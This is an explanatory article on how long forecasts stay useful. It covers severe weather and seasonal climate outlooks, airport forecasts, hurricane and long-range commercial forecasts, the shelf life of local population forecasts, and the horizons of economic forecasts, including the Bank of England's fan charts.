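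A day labelled "predictability too low" can also have a probability below 15% everywhere. On 30 April 2026, when days 6 to 8 had this label, the forecaster Kerr judged that severe probabilities for the middle of the following week were still under 15% because of the large uncertainty (discussion reproduced in Severe Weather Outlook's *Outlook for Thursday, May 7*, 2026). A user therefore learns little about the current probability from the choice of label, but does learn how the forecast might change. The ingredients for a widespread outbreak appear to be missing under "potential too low", whereas under "predictability too low" they may be present, and a risk area could appear as soon as the models agree.

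Twice that April, such areas appeared within a day. One day after Bentley's outlook, Severe Weather Outlook's *Day 4-8 Convective Outlook* (2026) had a 15% area for Friday 24 April as well as for Thursday. Earlier in the month, the forecaster Broyles had labelled all of days 5 to 8 "predictability too low" and explained that a threat area would have to wait until the models agreed better. By the next morning, Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 April both had 15% areas. Many other days kept the label, and two cases cannot show how often such quick changes happen, but they give someone planning an outdoor event a reason to check again the next day.

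The boundary between the labels is blurred. Bentley's comment on Wednesday, that more than an isolated threat was unlikely, could almost have supported "potential too low". Because "potential too low" is a forecast of a low probability, researchers can test it by counting how often severe storms occurred over many such days. They can't test "predictability too low" because it includes no probability to compare with the outcome.

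### What changed in March 2026

The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026) announced changes, starting about 2 March, to the outlooks for days 1 to 3. Forecasters now add one of three "conditional intensity groups" where they expect unusually strong storms. These groups describe how strong the tornadoes, wind or hail would be if severe weather occurs, separately from the chance that it will occur. The notice also added wind probabilities of 75% and 90% for days 1 and 2. The outlooks for days 4 to 8 still have only the 15% and 30% areas and the two labels.

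In a presentation on the change, the Storm Prediction Center reported that its forecasters had been making the intensity forecasts internally since late 2021, about four years before the public saw any, and had shown that they could tell the levels apart. The center also warns that each group describes a distribution of intensities over many events and that a single event is unlikely to match it. The same limit applies to any test of calibration.

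The presentation says the five risk categories keep their meaning, but the new conversion tables create a small mismatch between ranges. A 30% area is equivalent to an "enhanced" risk on days 4 to 8, but on day 3 it now counts as "slight" unless forecasters also assign it an intensity group. The category can therefore fall one step as the forecast day approaches, even though the probability is the same.

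### Three categories and "equal chances"

The Climate Prediction Center issues the outlooks for periods beyond the first week, and most of them do not describe particular weather events. An exception is the hazards outlook for days 8 to 14, which warns of dangers such as extreme heat or heavy snow. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-01* (2026), probabilities were due to become an official part of that outlook around 10 February 2026, after an experimental period.

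For its seasonal maps, the center classifies temperature and precipitation as below, near or above normal. It sets the boundaries so that each category contains a third of the seasons from 1991 to 2020. A winter counts as "above normal" in temperature if it is as warm as the ten warmest of those thirty winters. Without other information, each category has a probability of 33.3%.

A map that gives a town a 45% chance of an above-normal winter raises that category by 11.7 percentage points. The center normally leaves the middle category at 33.3% and takes the difference from the opposite one:

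- above normal: 45%
- near normal: 33.3%
- below normal: 21.7%

At 45%, above normal is the most likely category and about twice as likely as below normal, but there is still a 55% chance that the winter will not be above normal. The percentage measures confidence in the category, not how warm the winter would be, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean a warmer winter.

Forecasters label parts of the map "equal chances" where they see no reason to favour any category, which means that each has a 33.3% chance. The season is then twice as likely to fall outside the near-normal category as inside it, though people often read the label as a forecast of near-normal conditions. Unlike "predictability too low", "equal chances" is a complete probability forecast, but its skill is always zero because it is identical to the baseline. It may also be slightly wrong in a warming climate, because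 recent seasons fall in the warmest third of the 1991 to 2020 record more than a third of the time.

The center measures these outlooks with the Heidke skill score, which counts how often the favoured category occurred:

score = 100 × (correct forecasts − correct by chance) ÷ (all forecasts − correct by chance)

Guessing among three equally likely categories would get about a third of the forecasts right, or 100 out of 300. If 140 are correct, the score is 100 × (140 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100), or 20. A score of 0 means the forecasts did no better than guessing, and 100 means they were all correct. Averaged over several years, the center's scores have usually been in the tens or twenties for seasonal temperature and in single digits for precipitation.

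Those low scores are roughly what the stated probabilities imply. If every forecast gave 45% to the favoured category and was perfectly calibrated, 45% of them would be correct, for a score of about 17.5. The outlooks can therefore be well calibrated and still help only users who make many similar decisions, such as an energy company buying fuel for dozens of cities every winter, while offering almost nothing to a family choosing a wedding date.

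The score also depends on how forecasters use "equal chances". A forecaster who applies it to most of the map and favours a category only in the easiest places can score high on those places. The center therefore publishes one score that excludes the equal-chances areas and another that includes them, counting each such area as a third of a correct forecast. To interpret the score that excludes them, readers need to know the share of the map with a favoured category.

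### Airport forecasts with a stated period of validity

The National Weather Service issues terminal aerodrome forecasts, or TAFs, so that pilots and airlines always have an official forecast in force. Each TAF covers the area within about five miles of an airport. Forecasters issue a new one every six hours, and most are valid for 24 hours, or 30 at some large airports.

Each TAF states its valid period in its first line. The code 0506/0612, for example, means from 06:00 UTC on the 5th of the month to 12:00 UTC on the 6th, or 30 hours. The next scheduled forecast normally replaces the TAF long before this period ends, but the final hours give a crew departing on a long flight a forecast for its arrival.

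A TAF can also lapse early. The forecaster on duty compares it with incoming observations and amends it when conditions unexpectedly cross certain thresholds or look likely to. Two of these thresholds are a cloud ceiling of 1,000 feet and a visibility of three miles. Below either of them, pilots generally have to fly by instruments. If the forecast ceiling is 2,500 feet and the cloud unexpectedly drops to 800, the forecaster must amend the TAF. A drop from 9,000 feet to 7,000 is a larger error but requires no amendment, because it does not change how pilots may fly.

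The thresholds therefore make a forecast expire when the weather changes enough to affect the user's decisions. This works only if someone is monitoring the weather. If an airport's observations stop arriving, the forecaster can add a note that no amendments are scheduled, to warn pilots that errors in the forecast may go uncorrected.

### The end of the December hurricane numbers

Forecasters rarely withdraw a forecast because its record is poor. One of the few to do so was the hurricane research group at Colorado State University, which William Gray founded and Philip Klotzbach later led. For two decades, it published a forecast each December of how many storms and hurricanes would form in the Atlantic the following year, about six months before the season's official start in June.

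In December 2011, Klotzbach and Gray announced that they would stop giving these numbers. Their statistical methods had performed well on past seasons, but the forecasts they had issued over twenty years had shown no skill. This is a known danger of testing on old data, because a researcher who searches many possible predictors, such as sea temperatures and winds around the world, will find some that matched past hurricane counts by coincidence. These predictors make the method look skilful until it is tried on a season that was not in the data.

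The group kept the December report but replaced its single set of numbers with a discussion of the main influences on the coming season and rough probabilities for several levels of activity. Its first numerical forecast of the year now appears in April, when forecasters know more about the state of the oceans. The group thus shortened the lead time of its numbers from six months to two after checking them against outcomes in real time. The change took twenty years, perhaps partly because a forecast issued once a year yields only twenty results in that time, and it is hard to tell a small amount of skill from none in so small a sample.

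### Daily forecasts for 45 or 90 days

In 2013, the commercial forecaster AccuWeather began publishing day-by-day forecasts for 45 days ahead, and in 2016 it extended them to 90 days. The forecasts give a high and low temperature and the expected weather for each date, in much the same format as tomorrow's forecast. Many meteorologists objected that nobody can predict the weather on a particular day so far in advance.

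AccuWeather defended its long-range forecasts by saying that people have to plan trips and events weeks ahead and want some guidance, and that they should use the forecasts to see trends instead of relying on the details for a single day. The American Meteorological Society agrees that forecasts beyond one or two weeks can be skilful when they give the probability of a broad tendency, such as warmer or wetter conditions than normal, but says that forecasts of specific weather conditions at that range typically have low accuracy.

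Penn State's meteorology course page *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* gives the average error of daily high temperature forecasts from the US government's Weather Prediction Center. By 2017, it was about 3.0 to 3.5 degrees Fahrenheit three days ahead and 5.0 to 5.5 degrees seven days ahead. For a user who can accept an average error of 4 degrees, the absolute horizon was therefore around four days. By day 9 or 10, forecasts are often no more accurate than the normal temperature for the date. The same is typically true of daily forecasts for weeks or months ahead, and a Penn State class project found that some of these were less accurate than the normal temperature.

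Penn State's figure of day 9 or 10 is much earlier than the 16 to 23 days Buizza and Leutbecher found for the European ensemble. Penn State's figure concerns the error of a single number for a single place, while the European figure concerns a full set of probabilities averaged over large regions. Near the limit, a single forecast does worse than the long-run average.

The format of the commercial forecasts makes this problem worse, because daily figures that vary at random look more informative than repeating the normal temperature every day but are less accurate. If high temperatures in late April vary around a normal of 65 degrees with a standard deviation of 8, always forecasting 65 gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8 degrees. Random daily figures that vary as much as the real weather give an error of about 11 degrees.

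The defence based on trends therefore supports a forecast for the whole period rather than one for each day. If the forecaster has real information that late April will be warm, a statement that the two weeks will probably be warmer than normal contains all of it. A reader of the daily version has to average fourteen numbers and look up the normal temperature to get the same message, and most will read only the entry for the day of their event. The problem is worse for rain, which is harder to predict. Penn State notes that even one day ahead, official forecasts of an inch or more of rain get only a little more than half of the area right.

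The American Meteorological Society puts the limit of discernible skill at eight days for weather features smaller than a continent. It does not name the baseline or the test behind that number, so the number is hard to compare with the other limits. The society adopted the statement containing this limit in December 2021 and says it will remain in force until December 2026 unless the society's council replaces it sooner.

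## The shelf life of local population forecasts

Demographers can forecast a population years ahead because most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive now. Local authorities use these forecasts to decide where to build schools, sewage works and housing, but official agencies rarely state how many years ahead the forecasts are accurate enough for such decisions. In 2018 the demographer Tom Wilson, then at Charles Darwin University in Australia, and several colleagues proposed stating this period as a "shelf life". A shelf life is an absolute horizon because it depends on a fixed tolerance for error. With a tolerance of 10%, official forecasts for English local authorities have had a shelf life of about 6 years in London and at least 18 years elsewhere.

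### How demographers build a local forecast

The standard approach is the cohort-component method. According to ABS's *Population Projections, Australia methodology*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics starts with the number of males and females at each year of age and moves them forward one year at a time, applying assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration. For the total population, each step amounts to:

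next year's population = this year's population + births − deaths + arrivals − departures

Suppose forecasters expect a town of 20,000 people to have 240 births, 180 deaths, 1,500 arrivals and 1,200 departures every year. They would forecast growth of 360 people a year and a population of 23,600 after ten years. If only 1,350 people arrive each year, the town grows by 210 a year and reaches 22,100. A 10% error in arrivals alone makes the ten-year forecast too high by 1,500 people, or about 6%.

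Forecasters usually take these assumptions from the recent past. In England, the Office for National Statistics assumes that each area's births, deaths and migration will broadly repeat those of the previous five years, and then adjusts the local figures to add up to a national forecast.

Population forecasting works less well for small areas. A new estate of 400 homes might bring in 1,000 people, which is 0.1% of a city of a million but 20% of a town of 5,000. The forecaster may not know when the builders will finish. Wilson, Grossman and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Small Area Population Forecasts*, list further difficulties: less detailed data, boundary changes that cut records short, and random variation that hides the underlying trend. They note that errors rise rapidly once a population falls below about 10,000.

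Some agencies therefore use simpler methods for small places. Statistics Canada's *Population Projections for Census Divisions and Subdivisions, 2024 to 2049* (2025) projects each age group from its past change in size. If a town had 500 people aged 25 to 29 five years ago and has 450 aged 30 to 34 now, the model multiplies the number aged 25 to 29 today by 0.9 to project the number aged 30 to 34 in five years. If the group has grown from 500 to 550, the model adds 50 people instead of multiplying by 1.1, because repeated multiplication would produce runaway growth. The agency still published nothing for individual municipalities with fewer than 800 people, because the results became much less plausible below that size. This excluded 2,868 of Canada's 5,161 municipalities and equivalent areas, but only 2.2% of its population.

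### Counting the areas that stay within 10%

The shelf life of a set of forecasts is the longest lead time at which at least 80% of areas have a population within 10% of the forecast. Demographers count lead time from the jump-off year, the last year for which they have an estimate of the actual population. This is often a year or two before they issue the forecasts.

The invented table below gives the size of the error, in percent, for ten areas.

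| Area | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| G | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| H | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| I | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| J | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Share within 10% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The forecasts meet the standard at 5 and 10 years but not at 15, so the shelf life is 10 years. A forecaster can get a more exact figure by interpolating the eighth-smallest error, which determines whether 80% of areas pass. This error rises from 9% at year 10 to 13% at year 15, so if it rises steadily, it reaches 10% after about 11 years.

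Forecasts would look more accurate if judged by their median error, which is still only 8.5% after 15 years. But half of all areas have larger errors than the median, and a planner usually wants better odds. The 80% rule also connects shelf life to prediction intervals. If 80% of past outcomes fell within 9% of the forecast at a lead of ten years, then a range of 9% on either side of a new ten-year forecast is an 80% prediction interval, provided errors stay as large as before. The shelf life ends when that interval becomes wider than 10% on either side.

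### Results from Australia and England

Wilson and three colleagues introduced the idea of a shelf life in an evaluation of 30 years of local forecasts by Australia's state and territory governments. *Subnational population forecasts* (Wilson and Shalley 2019) gives the evaluation's main results. After ten years, the median error was 5.4% for all local areas but 13.3% for those that started with fewer than 1,000 people. More than half of the forecasts for these small areas were therefore off by over 10%, so their shelf life was less than ten years. Because size mattered so much, the researchers fitted a curve from which users could read the shelf life for an area of a given starting population, instead of giving a single figure for Australia.

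*The Shelf Life of Official Sub-National Population Forecasts in England* (Simpson, Wilson and Shalley, 2019) covered larger places. It compared 19 official forecasts, whose jump-off years ran from 1974 to 2014, to the best later population estimates. The first nine forecasts covered 108 areas and the other ten covered more than 300, which gave 40,729 pairs of forecast and outcome at leads of up to 23 years. The median error was under 2% for the first two years, about 5% at around ten years, and often closer to 10% than to 5% at around twenty years.

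Population size had little effect on forecast error in England, where almost every area had more than 20,000 people, and the type of area mattered more. Ten years ahead, the median error was 7% for London boroughs and 3% for shire districts, the smaller authorities outside the big cities. People move often between boroughs, and immigration, student housing and gentrification can change how many people live in the same buildings. In Kensington and Chelsea, forecasters expected the rapid growth of around 2000 to continue, but the population soon stabilised, and the forecast made from 2003 was 45% too high by 2013.

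Forecasts for London boroughs had a shelf life of about 6 years. Forecasts for other types of area lasted 18 years or longer, and among the single authorities, those for metropolitan districts such as Birmingham lasted longest.

A shelf life of 18 years does not mean that a planner can go on using the forecast for 18 years. English councils often plan housing land 15 years ahead, so they need a forecast that will still be accurate 15 years after they consult it. Simpson and colleagues therefore subtract the user's own planning period to get an "effective shelf life":

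effective shelf life = shelf life − how far ahead the user needs to look

A council making a 15-year plan can use a forecast with a shelf life of 18 years for three years after the jump-off year, and then needs a newer one. A London borough looking only five years ahead can use its forecast for one year. Compiling the data usually takes longer than that, so the borough's forecast is out of date for this purpose when it is published.

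The London forecasts are still useful. Simpson and colleagues found that the official forecasts for all areas did considerably better than a baseline of no population change at every lead time after the jump-off year. On that comparison the forecasts never reached a relative horizon, even though many had passed the absolute one. A borough that ignored the official figure and assumed no growth would probably do worse. It would do better to plan for a range. For Tower Hamlets in east London, the 2016-based forecast put the 2026 population at 355,000, and past errors for London boroughs imply an 80% interval of 53,000 people either side.

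### Why the number of older people lasts longer than their share

A forecast usually contains many figures, each with its own shelf life. Wilson calculated these shelf lives for Australia's national population by age in a 2023 article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*. *How confident can we be about forecasts of Australia's older population?*, a summary of that work, uses a stricter tolerance of 5%. Wilson obtained the errors by running the same forecasting model from many past starting years and comparing the results with what happened.

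One chart plots the shelf life of forecasts for each five-year age group. A plus sign marks the groups whose forecasts were still within the tolerance at 20 years. Wilson stopped there because too few forecast errors were available beyond that. Forecasts for all the groups from 55 to 59 upwards lasted at least 20 years. Those for young adults had shorter shelf lives because many young adults migrate, and those for children also lost accuracy quickly because both birth rates and migration are volatile.

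A second pair of charts shows forecasts from 2021 to 2041 for people aged 65 and over, one for their number and the other for their percentage of the population. The forecast of their number has a shelf life of at least 20 years, which covers the whole chart, but the forecast of their percentage has a shelf life of only 8 years, ending in 2029. Readers can see for which years past accuracy supports each forecast, without having to interpret a probability.

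The difference between the two figures comes from the denominator. Everyone who will be 65 or over in 2041 was at least 45 in 2021, and relatively few people migrate at those ages, so the forecaster mainly has to predict how many will die. The percentage also depends on the total population, which includes children not yet born and young migrants yet to arrive.

Suppose a forecaster expects 5 million older people in a population of 30 million, or 16.7%. The number of older people turns out to be exactly right, but extra births and immigration bring the total population to 32 million, so the actual percentage is 15.6%. The forecast percentage is off by more than 6% of its value, which exceeds the tolerance. A health department could still use the forecast number of older people to plan hospital beds, but a finance ministry comparing pensioners with taxpayers could not rely on the percentage.

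### What forecast users want and misunderstand

Wilson and Shalley surveyed Australian users of local and regional forecasts in early 2018 and received 82 responses, mostly from government staff. They then held three focus groups with 19 people in total. Of the 67 survey respondents who answered the question, 60 wanted information about uncertainty. The researchers had expected more resistance. The sample probably overstates demand, because people interested in the subject were more likely to take part.

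Four in five respondents knew that uncertainty increases with lead time, and three-quarters knew that it is greater for smaller areas, but only 63% could say what an 80% prediction interval means. Many users also treated the "high" and "low" versions of an official projection as the ends of such an interval. Those versions come from assumptions that the forecaster considers high or low, and have no stated probability, so nobody can say how often the outcome should fall between them. Only one respondent used the errors of previous forecasts.

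The survey also asked which figures people would use for an investment that depended on the population 30 years ahead. When the investment rose from 1 million to 1 billion Australian dollars, the share choosing a 95% interval rose from 21% to 38%, as the researchers had expected. But the share choosing the single central projection also rose, from 16% to 22%. Some participants explained that their managers or ministers insist on one figure. One recalled that government demographers had dropped a plan for probabilistic forecasts because users "just wanted one number".

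Shelf life suits that demand because it keeps the single forecast and adds a limit on how long it holds. Wilson had also suggested "use by" and "best before" dates in a 2018 brief, *Communicating population forecast uncertainty using perishable food terminology*. The focus groups understood the idea at once. One participant compared it to milk, which can go off a day early but is very unlikely to do so the day after purchase. Others thought it would help them brief politicians. Participants also doubted whether one rule could cover remote towns, very small populations and one-off events, and asked why the margin should be 10%. Wilson and Shalley concluded that the term needs more testing on real forecasts, because the groups had reacted only to an example.

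### The choice of 10% and 80%

Changing either threshold can greatly change the shelf life. In the invented table, a 5% tolerance cuts it from 10 years to 5, as does requiring 90% of areas to pass. Requiring only 60% extends it to 15 years.

Simpson and colleagues reply that 10% has some support from users. In British focus groups in the 1990s, local authority staff thought that forecasts with errors of that size would begin to lose credibility but could be acceptable if no major spending depended on them. The Australian groups were stricter, settling on 3% to 5% for large areas and 5% to 10% for small ones. With a tolerance of 3%, about half of the forecasts for English shire districts would have failed within ten years, so the long shelf lives outside London depend on a margin that many users would find too generous. The researchers say users should set the tolerance themselves, but add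 that few find this easy.

*Parkinson's disease mortality in the United States, 1999–2025* publishes a projection only if its average error at five years was 20% or less in tests on past data. The overall death forecast passed with 13.4%. The paper does not project as far as 2050, because its 27 years of data could not test a forecast of that length. Simpson and colleagues suggest that population agencies could likewise end their published forecasts at the end of the shelf life, which would make many of them much shorter than the usual 20 to 30 years.

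A forecast can also fall within a tolerance based on total population but be wrong about what matters to a planner. If a council expects a town of 50,000 to grow to 54,000 and it reaches only 51,000, the forecast is wrong by less than 6%, which is within the tolerance. But the town has grown by only a quarter of what was expected, and the council may have set aside land for the rest. One of the Australian participants raised this point, and would have accepted a 40% error in the total if the forecast change was right.

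### Whether past errors are a fair guide

A shelf life applies to a new forecast only if its errors grow as those of earlier forecasts did. The best evidence that errors do grow similarly comes from an American study that Wilson and colleagues describe in their review. The study produced trend forecasts for 2,482 counties from many past starting years. In most circumstances, the range that contained 90% of the errors in one period was a good guide to the range in the next.

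The evidence is thinner for the longest shelf lives. Simpson and colleagues had population estimates only up to 2017, and official forecasts for individual shire districts began in 1996, so they could test 20-year forecasts for these districts only with those made from 1996 or 1997. These forecasts cover hundreds of districts, but they rely on the same national assumptions and span the same two decades, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

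A structural break can make the whole record misleading. In November 2024, the Canadian government lowered its immigration targets after several years of record arrivals. Statistics Canada's local model, which continues recent trends, projected a 2029 population for Ontario 8.8% higher than the agency's medium-growth projection, which accounted for the new targets. By 2049 the gap was 26.1%. The agency scaled the local figures down to match before publishing them. The gap is between two projections and is not a measured error, but it shows that one policy decision could cause an error close to a 10% tolerance within five years.

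Simpson and colleagues accept this limit. They call intervals based on past errors conditional and warn that the intervals will fail if demographic trends change sharply, a main employer closes or a council approves a very large development. They also note that the official figures are projections of the last five years' trends, and that a council may use a projection to prevent the outcome it shows. A projection of rapid decline that prompts a successful rescue plan will count as an error in any later evaluation.

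### The areas that one number hides

London's 33 boroughs make up only about a tenth of English local authorities, so a single shelf life for England could hide a problem that affected all of them. If the forecast for every borough were off by more than 10%, nearly 90% of areas could still be within that limit. Giving each type of area its own shelf life solves this only partly. Outside London, the largest errors were in Forest Heath, a shire district in Suffolk with a large American air base, where the population rises and falls with military decisions. Its forecast would get the same shelf life as one for a quiet market town, because both would be classed as shire districts.

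A shelf life also does not show how large the errors may be in the remaining 20% of forecasts. In the invented table, the forecast for area J is already wrong by 21% at the end of the ten-year shelf life. Simpson and colleagues call their figures approximate for these reasons, and propose a statistical model that would combine an area's characteristics, such as its recent growth rate, with the record of earlier forecasts for the same area.

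## Economic forecasts and the effect of structural change

Economic forecasters often publish figures for two or three years ahead. Tests on past forecasts suggest that growth forecasts stop beating the long-run average after about two quarters, and inflation forecasts after about three. These limits apply only while the long-run average stays the same. If it changes, a forecasting model can go wrong at every lead time, and its prediction intervals will not show this.

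### The lead time at which a model runs out of content

In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a study for the Bank of Canada, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) estimate the *content horizon*, a term John Galbraith had introduced earlier. This relative horizon is the lead time beyond which a model forecasts no better than the baseline, the long-run mean of the series. "Content" is the model's skill relative to that baseline, calculated from squared errors.

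Many economic series drift back towards their mean after a shock. Suppose inflation averages 2%, and 80% of any deviation from that average remains one quarter later. If inflation is now 5%, the deviation is 3 points, and the best forecast for next quarter is 2 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.4%. For h quarters ahead:

forecast = mean + 0.8^h × current deviation

New shocks arrive every quarter, so the current deviation explains less of the outcome at longer horizons. At a horizon of h quarters, the model explains a share 0.8^(2h) of the variance. The exponent is doubled because variance is a squared quantity.

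| Quarters ahead | Forecast if inflation is now 5% | Share of variance explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 41% | 23% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 17% | 9% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 3% | 1% |

The last column compares the model's root-mean-square error with that of always forecasting 2%. An explained share of 17% reduces the typical error by only 9%.

The explained share never reaches zero in this example, so the horizon depends on how much content a user requires. Galbraith and Tkacz report horizons for thresholds of 10%, 5% and 2%, which here would give 5, 6 and 8 quarters. Real forecasters also have to estimate the mean and the rate of return to it from limited data, and errors in those estimates can push the content below zero.

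### Measured horizons for growth and inflation

Galbraith and Tkacz used American and Canadian data from 1969 to early 2004 to compare simple models, which use only a series' own past, with models that condense as many as 229 economic series into a few common factors. The best method had a horizon of zero to two quarters for quarterly growth in real GDP, depending on the threshold. The horizon for monthly growth in US industrial production was at most one month. Forecasts of twelve-month inflation still had content 36 months ahead, the longest lead they tested.

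Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about eighty published forecasting studies. The typical study of US GDP went up to eight quarters ahead, and the longest went to forty. They do not call forecasting so far ahead a mistake, because people may need a figure for a distant date whatever its quality. They suggest that forecasters who go past the horizon acknowledge how little information the forecast contains and refer readers to the long-run mean.

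Professional forecasters can use judgment and news that a statistical model lacks, but their horizons are also short. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tested the average forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collected for the G7 countries and the euro area between 1996 and 2016. One test compares the forecasts' squared error with the variance of the outcomes, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. They applied each test to the current quarter, then to the next, and so on until the forecasts failed it.

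The median horizon for quarterly GDP growth was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For inflation over the previous year, the median was 3 quarters on both tests. For consumer spending in Britain and Japan, even the estimate for the quarter in progress was uninformative on the first test.

The inflation result is weaker than it looks. Annual inflation two quarters from now combines four quarterly price rises, one of which is already known. A forecaster who adds the long-run average for the other three will beat the baseline by arithmetic alone. Forecasters also have some data for the current quarter, so before running the tests, Breitung and Knüppel expected a horizon of at least three quarters. They conclude that informative inflation forecasts are very difficult to make.

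Announced policy can lengthen a forecast horizon. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes in value-added tax in Japan and Britain, because governments usually announce such changes well in advance. When they put the Japanese periods back, the inflation horizon rose from three or four quarters to at least six, the limit of the survey. This was probably because the forecasters knew when taxes would rise, rather than because they understood the economy better.

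These tests may also make horizons look too short, because with at most 79 quarters of data they can miss skill that is real but small. In Breitung and Knüppel's simulations of series that were predictable four or more quarters ahead, their tests most often put the horizon at one quarter and found the full horizon in only 1% to 3% of runs. It is therefore safer to read the GDP result as "no detectable content after two quarters" than as "no content".

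Central banks have been forecasting further ahead. According to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), staff of the euro area's central banks began publishing projections for up to three years ahead in 2016. A long forecast does little harm if it stays near the historical average, as many do. The US inflation forecasts that Consensus Economics collected in 2016 settled at about 2.3% for the later quarters, almost exactly the average of the previous two decades.

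### When the long-run mean moves

One study found an inflation horizon of more than 36 months, and another found one of three quarters. The studies used different methods and covered different periods, which may explain the gap. Galbraith and Tkacz, whose data include the high inflation of the 1970s and the low inflation of the 1990s, warn that a shift in the mean may have exaggerated their result. If inflation averages 8% for ten years and 2% for the next ten, a forecast equal to the overall mean of 5% will be off by about 3 points nearly all the time. A forecaster who repeats last year's figure will usually beat that baseline years ahead, without predicting any of the ups and downs within either decade.

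The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that shifts in the long-run mean are the main cause of serious forecast failure. Most economic models contain an average or equilibrium to which their forecasts return. If the real average moves, the model keeps pulling its forecasts back to the old one. Such a shift makes past forecasts look better than they were, but new ones will be badly wrong if the forecaster has not noticed it.

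Suppose average inflation in the earlier example rises permanently from 2% to 4%, while 80% of each deviation still persists. Inflation normally varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the old model's forecasts once inflation has settled around 4%.

| Quarters ahead | Old model's forecast when inflation is 4% | Average error (points) | Model's 90% interval (points) | Outcomes inside the interval |
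|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.4 | ±1.0 | 83% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.2 | ±1.5 | 64% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 1.7 | ±1.6 | 48% |
| 12 | 2.1% | 1.9 | ±1.6 | 41% |

The model treats 4% as a temporary high and forecasts a fall that does not happen. It makes the same error in the next two quarters. Ordinary errors cancel out over time, but these forecasts are too low on average at every lead time. New data hardly help. If the forecaster re-estimates the mean from thirty years of data, and only the last year belongs to the new period, the estimate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

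Changes that leave the mean the same do less damage to forecasts. If mean inflation stays at 2% but only 50% of a deviation now persists, the old model's forecasts will be too high when inflation is above 2% and too low when it is below. These errors roughly cancel over time, and they are small whenever inflation is near its mean. A forecaster can therefore get several details of the economy wrong and still do reasonably well, as long as the mean is right.

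Clements and Hendry recommended methods that adapt quickly. One is to add the model's recent average error to its next forecast. Another is to forecast no change, which requires no estimate of the mean. In the example, a no-change forecast for eight quarters ahead has a typical error of 1.3 points, both before the shift and once inflation has settled at its new level. The old model's error is 1.0 before the shift and 1.9 after it. This helps to explain why very simple forecasts sometimes beat elaborate ones. However, no-change forecasts are typically less accurate than the model's as long as no shift occurs, and nobody can be sure whether two or three misses in a row are due to a shift or bad luck.

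### Lucas's argument and the reply to it

Some structural breaks have causes outside the economy, such as a war or a pandemic. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can also cause them by acting on a forecast. A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under past policies. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships that the government relied on when choosing it.

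The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is normally 5% and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as people expect 2% inflation, 4% inflation will go with 4% unemployment in the data. A government might then decide to accept 4% inflation permanently. But once workers and firms expect 4%, they build it into wages and prices, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and unemployment returns to 5%. A model that fitted the past data perfectly would therefore give the wrong forecast for the new policy.

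The same reasoning applies to the content horizon. If a central bank begins to respond more forcefully to inflation, inflation's deviations from its long-run mean may fade faster. If 50% of a deviation persists each quarter instead of 80%, the horizon at the 10% threshold falls from five quarters to one. Inflation would be steadier and forecasts of it more accurate in absolute terms, but a model's forecasts would improve less on simply predicting the long-run mean. Inflation targeting may be one reason for the short horizons that Breitung and Knüppel found for the period after 1996.

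The best-known reply came from another American economist, Christopher Sims, who argued in the early 1980s that true changes of regime are rare. Most policy decisions, he reasoned, such as raising interest rates by a quarter of a point, follow a familiar pattern that people already take into account. Old relationships should survive such decisions, so models estimated from past data remain useful for most policymaking. Others pointed out that Lucas had shown only that relationships can shift, and that how much they shift can be learned only from data. In tests in the late 1990s, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models designed to meet Lucas's objection were less stable than the older kind.

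Sims's reply is convincing for small, familiar decisions, but less so after a large shock, when behaviour can change without any new policy. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, describes forecasts which assumed that wages would make up for 80% of price inflation in both 2022 and 2023, when the actual figures were 90% and 60%. The share of British firms that change their prices every month also rose, from 22% in 2019 to 36% in 2022, according to a survey cited in the November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). For its latest forecast of how wages and prices will respond to expensive energy, the Bank used a model estimated over a period when households were paying unusual attention to inflation. This may be a better guide than the full record, but the Bank first has to judge which past period the present resembles.

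### How the Bank of England draws its uncertainty

The Bank of England, which aims to keep inflation at 2%, has shown its inflation forecasts as *fan charts* since 1996. These are bands of colour that start at the latest data and widen as the forecast looks further ahead. In the November 2026 charts, the darkest band and each of the two pairs of lighter bands around it should contain the outcome 30 times out of 100, so the whole fan should contain it 90 times out of 100.

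The Bank sets the fan's width at each lead time from its own forecast errors since 2004, excluding those made during the pandemic as exceptional. The fan for GDP also allows for later revisions to the official figures. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates, could once widen one side of the fan to show that it considered the risks lopsided, but it no longer does so.

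The central projection in the November fan chart assumes that interest rates follow the path implied by market prices in the 15 working days to 27 October, that oil and gas prices follow futures prices from the same days, and that the government carries out its October budget. The projection can change quickly when these assumptions do. The table shows projected inflation from the July and November reports.

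| Projection | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, central | 2.1% | 1.9% | – |
| November, central | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| November, weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| November, adverse inflation | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The central projection for the end of 2027 almost doubled in just over three months, mainly because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices.

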